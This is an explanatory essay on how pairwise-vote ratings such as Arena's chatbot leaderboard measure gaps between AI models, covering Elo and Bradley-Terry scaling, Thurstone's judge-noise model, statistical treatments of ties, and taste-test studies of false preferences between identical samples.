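# Ties, judges' limits and the measured gap between frontier AI models

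## What a rating built from pairwise votes measures

In a paired comparison, a person looks at two items and says which is better, or that neither is. The method suits things that people find hard to score. Two tasters may give the same wine seven and five out of ten, yet both can usually say which of two wines they prefer. Answers from AI chat systems are also hard to score, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over scores because they could not easily hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

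The website now called Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to a prompt they wrote and asks them to pick the better one, call a tie or mark both as bad. It reveals the models' names only after the vote. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that developers also train models on such comparisons. Developers fit a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score any answer, and then train another model to write answers that score well.

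### From votes to points

The usual route from votes to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $w_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

An item twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. Logarithms turn the ratio of strengths into a difference, which is easier to work with. If $\beta_i = \log w_i$, then

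$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j.$$

The left side is the log-odds of a win, so the model assumes that these log-odds equal the difference between two ratings. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that the standard version does not allow ties, though statisticians had added them as a third outcome by 1970.

Leaderboards mostly print these ratings on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the expected win rate of A is

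$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Smaller gaps mean a good deal less than newcomers tend to expect:

| Rating gap (Elo points) | Odds for the higher-rated system | Expected win rate, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
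| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Near an even match, seven points are worth about one percentage point of win rate. Seven points is also the distance between the two leaders on Arena's list of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520. If every vote between them named a winner, Carbon would win about 51 in 100. On the site's first leaderboard, from early May 2023, the model in first place stood 87 points above the one in second, which corresponds to a win rate of 62 percent. (That first list held only nine models, of very uneven quality, so the two figures do not make a trend.)

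Maximum likelihood estimation finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It gives every vote the same weight regardless of date, which makes sense for a model that does not change. Chess federations instead update ratings game by game because players improve and decline.

The formula is simple because it makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A has to beat C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. Win rates that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 allow a quick check. GPT-4-Turbo won 68 percent of its battles with an older version of GPT-4, and that older version won 59 percent against Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Multiplying the odds predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 75 percent of its battles with Mixtral, which matches the observed figure. In *Chatbot Arena*,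 the post that introduced the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison using the first 4,700 votes and found that ratings predicted win rates "relatively well".

### Why only gaps have meaning

Add 500 points to every rating on a leaderboard and no prediction changes, because the formula uses nothing but differences. Somebody has to fix the zero point by convention. Arena multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, so that the results look like chess ratings, and describes the step as "purely cosmetic". (The factor of 400 gives Elo points when the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. For natural logarithms the factor is about 173.7.)

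A rating of 1,527 is therefore no evidence that a model's answers are good. If every model on the list improved by the same amount, the gaps between them would not change. A reader also can't compare a single rating across two separately fitted lists. In mid-November 2026, Arena offered its text ranking both with and without ties counted. The top model had 1,526 points with ties and 1,550 without them, but the 24-point difference is not an advantage of any kind. The top model's distance from the others within each list is meaningful, and it differs between the two lists.

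### What a confidence interval covers

The older GPT-4 and Mistral Medium split their battles evenly in the 2024 data, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they should have done equally well against Meta's Llama-2-70b. Mistral Medium won 69 percent of its battles against Llama and GPT-4 won 62 percent, but Mistral Medium faced Llama only 45 times, and luck alone can easily shift a win rate based on 45 votes by ten percentage points.

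A confidence interval measures this kind of luck. The public ranking code from LMArena, as the site's company was then called, computes 95 percent intervals. If the voting were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals should contain the true rating, meaning the rating that unlimited votes from the same pool of voters with the same kinds of prompts would produce. On the mid-November list with ties counted, the top model had 4,273 votes and an interval of plus or minus 10 points. The second had 20,779 votes and an interval of plus or minus 5, which roughly fits the usual pattern that four times as many votes halve the interval's width. The two intervals overlapped almost entirely, so Arena gave both models a possible rank from first to third.

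The interval does not account for voters' mistakes. Chiang and colleagues tested for these by giving graduate students at Berkeley 160 randomly drawn battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The public had given GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 76.3 percent against GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the two students who judged the same battles gave it 82.5 and 89.4 percent. On the Elo scale, these are gaps of about 203, 269 and 370 points. The public also gave GPT-4-Turbo a lower win rate against Llama-2-13b than either student did.

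The sample is small, and the two students, though careful, ended up 100 points apart, so their judgments are a weak reference standard. But both students put GPT-4-Turbo further ahead of each opponent than the public had. Chiang and colleagues also found that the students agreed with each other somewhat more often than the public agreed with them, and attributed most of that difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A million more votes from the same public would have narrowed the interval around the public's figure, but would not have moved that figure towards the students'.

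### Three reasons for a small gap

If two systems are a few points apart and there are enough votes to make luck an unlikely explanation for the gap, three other explanations remain.

The systems may be alike, at least on the prompts that people bring, though how alike depends heavily on the subject. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7 percent on programming games in Python and 53.3 percent on film recommendations, equivalent to leads of nearly 600 and about 23 Elo points. An overall rating averages over whatever mix of topics voters bring. Where the systems are alike, the small gap is accurate and the voting doesn't need fixing. A buyer can then choose by price (Gemini 4 Argon costs about 3 cents for a typical task on Arena's figures, against 5 cents for Carbon), and an evaluator who suspects a difference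 elsewhere has to test the systems on harder prompts.

The gap may also be smaller because of how ties are counted. Suppose that out of 100 votes, 45 go to A, 30 go to B and 25 are ties. A wins 60 percent of the decisive votes, which gives a gap of about 70 points. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, adopted the rule of counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. Under that rule, the same votes give A a 57.5 percent share and a gap of about 53 points. The smaller gap is a fair summary of all 100 votes, and it misleads only readers who use it to estimate how often A wins when voters pick a winner. Using the votes already collected, a leaderboard can prevent this misreading by publishing the tie rate and the gap from decisive votes next to the rating, or by fitting a model that treats a tie as a separate outcome.

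In Arena's two lists from November 2026, first and tenth place were 29 points apart with ties counted and 36 points apart with ties left out. Leaving out ties widens the gap by about a quarter, but raises first place's corresponding win rate against tenth only from 54 to 55 percent. Ties therefore account for some of the closeness among the leading models, but most of it remains without them.

The remaining possibility is that one system is better and the judges do not perceive it. Voters can respond only to the quality they perceive. According to Chen and colleagues, the perceived quality of the same answer can vary from one task to another, and a voter who reads the answer closely will find more wrong with it. A false date in an otherwise fluent reply lowers its real quality, but people who don't know the date and don't look it up won't vote against the reply because of it. Neither more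 votes nor a better treatment of ties will reveal the difference. Detecting it requires judges with more knowledge, more time or tools for checking, or else tests with known answers.

Votes can split evenly, perhaps with many ties, either because two systems are equally good or because nobody notices the difference between them. In the film recommendations, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b may have been about equally good, or the judge, itself a language model, may have been unable to tell good recommendations from mediocre ones. This distinction matters a great deal now that leading models are a few points apart. Can ratings built from pairwise votes, with ties allowed, still separate two systems when the judges barely notice the difference, or don't notice it at all?

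## How judge noise became a scale and ties a third outcome, 1927 to 1970

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase in a weight that people can detect is roughly a fixed fraction of that weight. Someone who can just tell 103 grams from 100 needs about 206 grams to notice a change from 200. In 1860 Gustav Fechner made this "just noticeable difference" a unit of sensation. He counted the steps between a weak stimulus and a strong one and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of physical intensity. But a person who compares the same two weights a hundred times may pick the heavier one 60, 75 or 90 times, so the experimenter has to choose by convention which percentage counts as noticing.

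### Thurstone's law

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, started from this inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure qualities that can't be measured in grams or centimetres, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He reasoned that if an observer gives different answers about the same two specimens on different occasions, the observer's reaction to a specimen must vary. He called that reaction the "discriminal process", a name he had introduced in *Psychophysical Analysis* because it didn't commit him to any view of what happened inside the observer. An item's perceived quality varies around an average from one look to the next, and the standard deviation of that variation is the judge noise.

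Suppose that items A and B have average perceived qualities $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, with judge noise $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and that the two impressions have a correlation of $r$. On each occasion the judge gets one impression of each item and picks the higher. If both impressions follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so does their difference, with a mean of $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and a variance of $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B$. A wins whenever the difference comes out above zero, so

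$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Thurstone used the formula in the other direction. He took an observed win rate, looked up the matching $x$ and got a distance between the two items.

In this full form the law has too many unknowns. If every pair can have its own correlation, each new comparison adds an unknown along with its equation, and the equations never catch up. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. A judge in a generous mood will think better of both specimens, which makes $r$ positive, while a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes $r$ negative. For complicated items such as handwriting he considered it safe to set $r$ to zero. Case V, the simplest,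 also gives every item the same judge noise $\sigma$. The law then shrinks to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma}.$$

Here $d'$ (d-prime) is the sensitivity, the difference in average perceived quality divided by the judge noise. The square root of two appears because each comparison contains the noise of two impressions. A sensitivity of 1 gives a win rate of 76 percent, as does a 200-point Elo gap. By the same conversion, the seven-point gap between Arena's two leaders in November 2026 corresponds to a difference in perceived quality of about 3.5 percent of the judge noise.

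For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes impressions of each item normally distributed, so he did not claim their normality as a discovery. The definition can be checked, because the same spacing has to work for every item. Case II extends the law to a group in which each person judges a pair only once, and there the normal distribution is an assumption. Thurstone thought it safe unless the group "is split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against some feature of the items. Public voting on chatbots is a Case II design, so its judge noise includes differences between voters as well as variation in each voter's own impressions.

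### Noise as the unit of measurement

If every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ is multiplied by ten, all the win rates stay the same. Votes therefore cannot show how large the judge noise is in any outside unit, and Thurstone made the noise itself the unit. He stressed in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that this noise belongs to a single item, whereas the error an experimenter observes in a comparison combines the noise of two items.

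Doubling the judge noise therefore halves every gap on the scale, even though the items have not changed. A sensitivity of 1 becomes 0.5, and the win rate falls from 76 to 64 percent. The Elo gap falls from 200 points to about 99, which isn't exactly half because Elo ratings use a slightly different curve. Two groups of voters can rate the same systems and agree on the order, yet produce leaderboards with quite different spreads between scores.

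The Berkeley students' judgments gave GPT-4-Turbo leads of 269 and 370 points, compared with 203 from the public's. If the public differed from the students only in noise, its noise would have to be about 1.3 times that of one student and 1.8 times that of the other. The students may instead have spotted errors that the public missed, which would lower the average perceived quality of the weaker model's answers without changing the noise. The win rates for one pair of models fit both explanations equally well, because they depend only on the ratio of the difference in quality to the noise.

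Case V also hides any variation in noise from item to item. Thurstone worked through an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Specimen B is better than A by one unit of A's noise, and C is better than B by one unit of B's noise. The noise in judgments is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B then beats A in 71 percent of judgments, and C beats B equally often. The two steps look equal in the votes, but the second is 1.5 times as large as the first. Similarly, if a chat system's answers vary widely in quality from prompt to prompt, its lead in average quality could produce fewer wins than the same lead held by a steadier system.

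Weber and Fechner could check a judge's answers against a balance. Thurstone's law needs no such check, which is why it works for handwriting. He wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in the law are proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. If most judges make the same mistake, the law will place the worse item higher.

The method also depends on judges disagreeing. If A beats B every time, the formula gives an infinite distance. A win rate of 99 percent gives a less precise estimate of the distance than one of 55 percent, so Thurstone gave such lopsided pairs less weight. He noted that psychological scales come from comparisons in the "subliminal or barely supraliminal range", meaning differences that people miss or barely notice. Chatbots a few points apart are therefore the kind of material he had in mind.

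### Bradley and Terry in the tasting room

Thurstone's examples came from schools and laboratories. Bradley traces his interest to food testing in *Paired Comparisons* (1982), a review he wrote thirty years after the model named after him. Tasters tire quickly and lose track of samples, so it helps to give them only two at a time.

One example in the 1952 paper compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Two tasters each compared every pair of diets five times. In the combined results, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is well within the range of luck. But the first taster chose the first diet in only one of ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven of ten. By the usual large-sample approximation, which is rough for 30 judgments, luck would produce a disagreement that strong about once in 70 experiments. The two tasters did not meet Thurstone's condition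 that the group should not be split, so pooling their votes cancelled out their opposing preferences and made the diets look alike.

Unlike Thurstone, Bradley and Terry derived their formula by assigning each item a positive "worth" and setting its win rate in proportion. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had done the same for chess players in 1929. Bradley shows that the model is equivalent to Thurstone's Case V with logistic instead of normal noise in the judge's perceived difference. The logistic curve is also bell-shaped, with somewhat heavier tails and a standard deviation of about 1.8. Bradley reports that the two versions give very similar results in practice, and he prefers the logistic one because statisticians had extended it further.

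Logistic and normal noise gave similar results on one set of product comparisons. In 1958 Fleckenstein, Freund and Jackson published comparisons in which 30 secretaries judged five brands of typewriter ribbon (Bradley, in his review, calls them carbon papers). Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted both kinds of noise to these data. The best and worst brands were 1.94 units apart with logistic noise and 1.10 with normal noise. Dividing 1.94 by 1.8 to put it on the normal scale gives 1.08. Both versions fitted the data well.

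Bradley-Terry ratings and the Elo points on a leaderboard are therefore also measured in units of the judges' noise. The factor of 400 scales the numbers, but the difference in quality that one point represents depends on how noisy the judges are.

In Bradley's experience with food and consumer products, the model usually fit. When it didn't, one item often had a characteristic the others lacked, and tasters judged it on that.

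### What to do with "no difference"

Thurstone's law applies when the judge must name a winner. It treats any perceived difference above zero as a vote for A. Thurstone admitted that this was "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences but did not pursue the problem. Food companies had to deal with ties because their tasters kept saying that two samples were the same.

*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, lists the ways researchers handled ties. Some forbade them. Others allowed them but then ignored them or divided them between the two items, equally or at random. The dissertation points out that forbidding ties amounts to assuming that judges can perceive every difference. In *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, a master's thesis from the same institute,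 Wong (1960) complains that the common practices in food testing wasted the information in "no preference" answers.

Dropping ties was defensible. By Bradley's account, Hemelrijk showed in 1952 that the most powerful test of whether two items differ leaves ties out. A tie favours neither item, so it cannot help show which one the judges prefer. In 1959 Gridgeman replied, in effect, that the right treatment depends on the purpose of the experiment. Suppose 30 tasters prefer a new recipe, 20 prefer the old one and 50 have no preference, while in a second test the figures are 30, 20 and 950. Both tests give the same evidence that the recipes differ, because the votes for each recipe are the same. But a company estimating its market share would be wrong to treat the two results alike, because almost all the tasters in the second test had no preference.

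### Three models with a tie as an outcome

Between 1960 and 1970, statisticians published three models that give ties their own probability. Two of them keep Thurstone's assumption that judges' impressions are noisy and add a tie threshold. The judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds the threshold, and otherwise declares a tie.

Glenn and David (1960) combined the threshold with normal noise. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in average perceived quality and $\tau$ the tie threshold, both measured in standard deviations of the perceived difference. Then

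$$P(A) = \Phi(\Delta - \tau), \qquad P(B) = \Phi(-\Delta - \tau), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \Phi(\tau - \Delta) - \Phi(-\tau - \Delta).$$

For two equal items, $\Delta$ is zero and the tie rate is $2\Phi(\tau) - 1$. With a threshold of $\tau = 0.32$, about a quarter of the votes are ties.

Wong tested this model on twelve experiments with coloured tiles and four consumer studies from General Foods. With normal noise, the model fit acceptably in nine of the sixteen. At the significance level used, chance alone should have caused only one or two failures. Replacing the normal curve with a different one helped in none of the seven failures, so the shape of the noise was probably not the cause. A single threshold for all judges and all pairs may be too crude. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) later made the same criticism about chatbot votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

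Rao and Kupper (1967) put the same threshold into the Bradley-Terry model. Write $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the two strengths, $\eta$ for the threshold on the log-odds scale and $\theta = e^{\eta}$. Then

$$P(A) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + \theta w_B}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{w_B}{\theta w_A + w_B},$$

and ties take up the rest. When the strengths are equal, A and B each win with probability $1/(1+\theta)$, which leaves a tie rate of

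$$\frac{\theta - 1}{\theta + 1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\eta}{2}\right).$$

When $\eta = 0$, there are no ties and the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Agresti explains that Glenn and David's model and Rao and Kupper's model differ only in the kind of noise they use.

Davidson (1970) took another approach. He started from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, by which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If a tie is just one more option, then offering it should leave the odds between A and B alone. Davidson made the three outcomes proportional to

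$$w_A, \qquad w_B, \qquad \nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}.$$

The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths. It makes ties most likely between equal items and less likely as the strengths become more unequal. The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and for equal items the tie rate is $\nu/(2+\nu)$.

Dividing A's probability by B's brings out the main difference between the models. In Davidson's, the common denominator cancels and the odds among decisive votes are exactly $w_A/w_B$. In Rao and Kupper's they are

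$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{w_A}{w_B} \cdot \frac{\theta w_A + w_B}{w_A + \theta w_B}.$$

If A is the stronger item and ties are possible, the second fraction is greater than 1, so A wins a larger share of the decisive votes than its strength alone would suggest. This is because a judge votes decisively only when the perceived difference is fairly large, and large differences in the wrong direction are rarer than small ones. Glenn and David's model behaves the same way.

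Suppose A would beat B in two-thirds of votes if judges had to choose, and each model is set so that equal items would tie in 25 percent of votes.

| Model | A wins | B wins | Ties | Odds among decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn and David | 54.5% | 22.7% | 22.9% | 2.40 to 1 |
| Rao and Kupper | 54.5% | 23.1% | 22.4% | 2.36 to 1 |
| Davidson | 50.7% | 25.4% | 23.9% | 2.00 to 1 |

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to 120 Elo points and odds of 2.36 to 1 to 149. Discarding the ties and fitting a plain Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes gives the forced-choice gap if Davidson is right, and a gap 29 points wider if Rao and Kupper are right. The gap from decisive votes is a convenient reference for judging compression, but its meaning depends on why people call ties.

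An experimenter could find out by asking everyone who called a tie to choose anyway. In the example above, under Davidson's model, those people would favour A by 2 to 1, as the others did. Under Rao and Kupper's model, only about 54 percent of them would choose A, because they would be relying on a small perceived difference that favours A only slightly more often than B. And if people cannot distinguish a perceived difference inside the threshold from none, as in Wong's account of Glenn and David's model, they would be guessing and would split evenly.

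Without such an experiment, the data are seldom enough to choose between Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's. Bradley called the choice a matter of "intuitive appeal", since the two usually give very similar results. Their results differ more for lopsided pairs. With the settings used in the table, two items with strengths in a ratio of 100 to 1 would tie in 6 percent of votes under Davidson's formula and 1 percent under Rao and Kupper's.

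Another property that helped Davidson's model become popular is that its estimates depend on the votes only through the total number of ties and, for each item, its wins plus half its ties, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. If every item meets every other equally often, the model therefore ranks the items in the same order as the half-win rule, which is equivalent to a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. This holds for any value of $\nu$, but it doesn't show whether the half-win rule gets the size of the gaps right.

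Researchers still disagree about how to estimate the model. Davidson fitted the strengths and the tie parameter together. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) argues for fitting the strengths first, then holding them fixed while fitting the tie parameter. The paper also suggests borrowing that parameter from similar data when nobody has recorded the number of ties.

### Two chocolate puddings

Davidson's own example was a tasting of six brands of chocolate pudding. The data are included in PlackettLuce and hyper2, two packages for the statistical language R. Tasters made 745 comparisons across the 15 pairs and had no preference in 202 of them, or 27 percent.

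Tasters compared brands 1 and 2 a total of 57 times. Brand 1 won 19, brand 2 won 22 and 16 were ties. Davidson's estimates, which use all 15 pairs, are 0.1388 for the strength of brand 1, 0.1730 for brand 2 and 0.7468 for $\nu$. The geometric mean of the two strengths is 0.1550, and multiplying it by $\nu$ gives 0.1157 for a tie. The three terms add up to 0.4275, so the probabilities are

$$P(1) = \frac{0.1388}{0.4275} = 32.5\%, \qquad P(2) = \frac{0.1730}{0.4275} = 40.5\%, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{0.1157}{0.4275} = 27.1\%.$$

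In 57 tastings, that means 18.5 wins for brand 1, 23.1 for brand 2 and 15.4 ties, close to what happened. The ratio of the strengths is 1.25, or 38 Elo points in favour of brand 2. The pair's own decisive votes, 22 to 19, would give only 25 points. The estimate is higher because it also uses the two brands' results against the other four.

The threshold models give slightly different results for the same 57 votes. Fitted to this pair alone, Rao and Kupper's model gives a gap of 20 points instead of 25, because the threshold accounts for part of brand 2's lead among decisive votes. On the log-odds scale, the threshold is 0.58 and the difference between the brands is 0.11. Glenn and David's model gives a threshold of 0.36 and a difference of 0.07 on its own scale. In both models, the difference between the puddings is about a fifth of the difference a taster must perceive before naming a winner.

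None of this proves brand 2 is better. If the two were equal, 41 decisive votes would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 19 about three times in four. A test in the hyper2 documentation compares all six brands together, using a slightly different model for ties. It finds that six equally good puddings would show differences as large as these in about 36 percent of experiments. The puddings may be equally good, or 745 tastings may be too few to show a difference.

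### Differences below the threshold

It seems odd that a real difference of 0.07 units can affect the votes when a taster must perceive a difference of at least 0.36, about five times as large, before naming a winner. We would expect every vote to be a tie.

That would be true if there were no noise. But the threshold applies to the difference a taster perceives on one occasion, which is the real difference plus noise. Brand 2 wins when noise pushes the perceived difference up by at least 0.29, and brand 1 wins when noise pushes it down by at least 0.43. Noise goes up and down equally often, but pushes of at least 0.29 are more common than pushes of at least 0.43, so brand 2 wins more often. The same argument works for any real difference, however small, as long as noise sometimes pushes the perceived difference past the threshold.

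Judges can therefore be too consistent. In the table below, the standard deviation of the noise in the perceived difference varies, while the tie threshold stays at 1 and the real difference stays at 0.3.

| Noise in the perceived difference | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 24.2% | 9.7% | 66.1% | 14.5 points |
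| 2 | 36.3% | 25.8% | 37.9% | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 43.1% | 37.3% | 19.7% | 5.8 points |

With very little noise everyone calls a tie, and a million votes would reveal nothing. With a great deal of noise there are plenty of decisive votes but they are close to coin flips. For small differences, A's lead as a share of all votes is approximately

$$\frac{2\delta}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t}{s}\right),$$

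where $\delta$ is the real difference, $t$ the threshold, $s$ the noise and $\varphi$ the height of the normal curve. The lead is largest when the noise equals the threshold. It is also proportional to $\delta$, so halving the real difference roughly halves the lead without removing it.

Averaging over many votes can reveal a small difference without any individual taster getting better at telling the brands apart. A lead grows in proportion to the number of decisive votes, while its random error grows only with the square root of that number. In the middle row of the table, 100 votes would give A about 24 wins to 10, already a fairly clear result. The pudding comparison needs many more votes. If brand 2's true advantage among decisive votes is 22 to 19, the lead takes roughly a thousand tastings of that one pair to reach twice its standard error.

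Other biases can be mistaken for preferences this small. For example, tasters may favour whatever they taste first. Experimenters usually respond by serving each order equally often, but Bradley notes that this does not cancel the effect exactly under the available models of order effects. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters when one item wins 70 percent of the time, but it is as large as the preference itself when the true figure is 50.5 percent.

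Averaging votes cannot reveal a difference that no voter perceives, such as a false date that nobody recognises. If two answers differ only in this way, their average perceived qualities are equal, so $\Delta$ is zero and the votes favour neither answer, however many people vote.

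## What taste tests found about people who cannot tell two products apart, 1990s to 2012

A biscuit maker replaces the butter in its recipe with a cheaper fat and asks 100 people which version they prefer. Fifty choose the old biscuit and fifty choose the new one. This could mean that nobody can taste the change, so the company can make the switch and save money. The same split could also mean that everybody can taste the change and half of them dislike it, so the switch will lose the company customers.

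Sensory scientists, who run taste tests for food companies, ask separately whether people can tell two products apart and which one they prefer, and they usually ask different people. According to Lawless's *Quantitative Sensory Analysis* (2013), companies typically give a difference test to 40 to 80 employees, often after checking their sense of taste. These employees need not be buyers of the product. Companies give a preference test to 100 or more regular users, without checking their sense of taste.

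People who can't tell two products apart won't agree on a favourite, so a lopsided preference in a well-run test shows both that people can tell the difference and which product they prefer. An even split leaves open whether they can tell the difference, and tests of close competitors tend to produce even splits.

### Preferences between identical samples

One apparent remedy is to let tasters say they have no preference. If they did so whenever they could not tell two samples apart, the tie rate would show how many people perceive no difference. Several research groups checked whether tasters do this by giving them two samples of the same product.

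In 1980 Ennis and Collins mailed pairs of cigarettes to consumers' homes. Cigarette A came from the beginning of a production run and B from the end of the same run. 40 percent of people preferred A, 40 percent preferred B and only 20 percent had no preference. The experiment covered four brands and 1,787 people, and the results hardly varied between brands.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested more than 2,000 consumers, mostly with identical potato chips. About 30 percent chose "no preference", whether that option came first, second or third on the answer sheet, with no significant difference between the positions. The other 70 percent said they preferred one of the two identical chips. When the sheet offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, up to about 60 percent of tasters chose one of them.

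Korean tasters in the same study chose "no preference" less often than Americans. *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019) found a similar contrast between 96 Americans and 192 Japanese who compared grapefruit juices. When the two juices were identical, 24 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Japanese chose "no preference".

Some of these preferences may come from real sensations, since two chips from one bag are not exactly alike and the first can change how the second tastes. Others probably come from the question, since people who hear "which do you prefer?" may assume there is something to prefer. Kim, Lee and colleagues measured this pressure with identical chips, orange juices and cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008). A majority of consumers reported false preferences. Slightly fewer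 did so when they scored each sample for liking and the researchers compared the scores. A six-point scale produced fewer false preferences than a nine-point one, simply because two scores match more often when there are fewer to choose from.

The extra options in the chip experiment roughly doubled the tie rate without changing the chips or anyone's sense of taste. So a tie rate depends on the ballot as well as on what people perceive. Arena's ballot also has two options that name no winner, which probably explains part of its tie rate.

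### Sensitivity and threshold from three counts

A useful analysis has to separate how well tasters perceive a difference from how readily they declare a tie. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, do this with the same kind of threshold model that Glenn and David had published in 1960. ("2-AC" stands for two-alternative choice, a paired comparison with a "no difference" option.) With $d'$ and $\tau$ both in units of the judge noise for a single item, and A as the better item, Glenn and David's formulas become

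$$P(B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau - d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(B) + P(\text{tie}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

and A wins the remaining votes. The three counts supply two independent proportions, which is just enough to find two unknowns.

Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023), in the *R-companion* to that paper, work through a panel of ten. Two tasters choose B, two find no difference and six choose A. B's share is 20 percent, and B's wins and the ties together make 40 percent. The points on the normal curve with 20 and 40 percent of the area below them are −0.842 and −0.253. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives

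$$-\tau - d' = -1.190, \qquad \tau - d' = -0.358.$$

The threshold is half the distance between these values, or 0.416. The sensitivity is their average with the sign reversed, or 0.774. If the ten people had been forced to choose, A's expected win rate would have been 71 percent. With so few people, the 95 percent interval for the sensitivity is wide, from −0.27 to 1.86, which corresponds to win rates between 42 and 91 percent.

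Panels with the same sensitivity can have very different tie rates. Sensitivity is 1 in every row of the table below. The middle row uses a threshold that Christensen and colleagues chose for another example, and the last row describes a much more cautious panel.

| Tie threshold | A wins | B wins | Ties | Gap from decisive votes | Gap under the half-win rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% | 200 points | 200 points |
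| 0.5 | 63.8% | 14.4% | 21.7% | 258 points | 188 points |
| 1.5 | 36.2% | 3.9% | 60.0% | 389 points | 116 points |

All three panels perceive the items equally well, but caution nearly doubles the gap measured from decisive votes and cuts the gap by two-fifths when ties count as half-wins. A leaderboard that counted ties this way would make the two items look closer just because its voters were reluctant to name a winner.

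Equal tie rates can also hide different sensitivities. Christensen and colleagues invent a study in which 100 women and 100 men compare two products. Each group declares 20 ties, but the women choose the better product 60 times and the men 70 times. With a common threshold, the sensitivities come out at 0.79 and 1.24. (Even with 100 people in each group, luck alone would produce a difference that large about once in 15 studies.)

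For identical samples the sensitivity is zero, so the tie rate alone gives the threshold:

$$\tau = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+T}{2}\right).$$

Applied to the experiments above, the formula gives these values:

| Identical samples | "No preference" | Tie threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 20% | 0.36 |
| Potato chips, one "no preference" option | about 30% | 0.54 |
| Potato chips, two or three such options | up to about 60% | 1.19 |
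| Grapefruit juice, American tasters | 24% | 0.43 |
| Grapefruit juice, Japanese tasters | 9% | 0.16 |

The parameter $\tau$ describes how people respond, and the model cannot separate differences they can't taste from differences they taste but choose not to report. Calling it a threshold of perception would be misleading, because changing the answer sheet can double it.

The basic calculation also assumes that everyone has the same preference. The *R-companion* includes a study in which consumers compared two yoghurts several times each, so that a larger model could estimate how much people differed. In one condition, the average sensitivity was 0.94 in favour of yoghurt A, with a standard deviation of 1.65 across consumers. On those figures, about 28 percent of consumers leaned towards yoghurt B.

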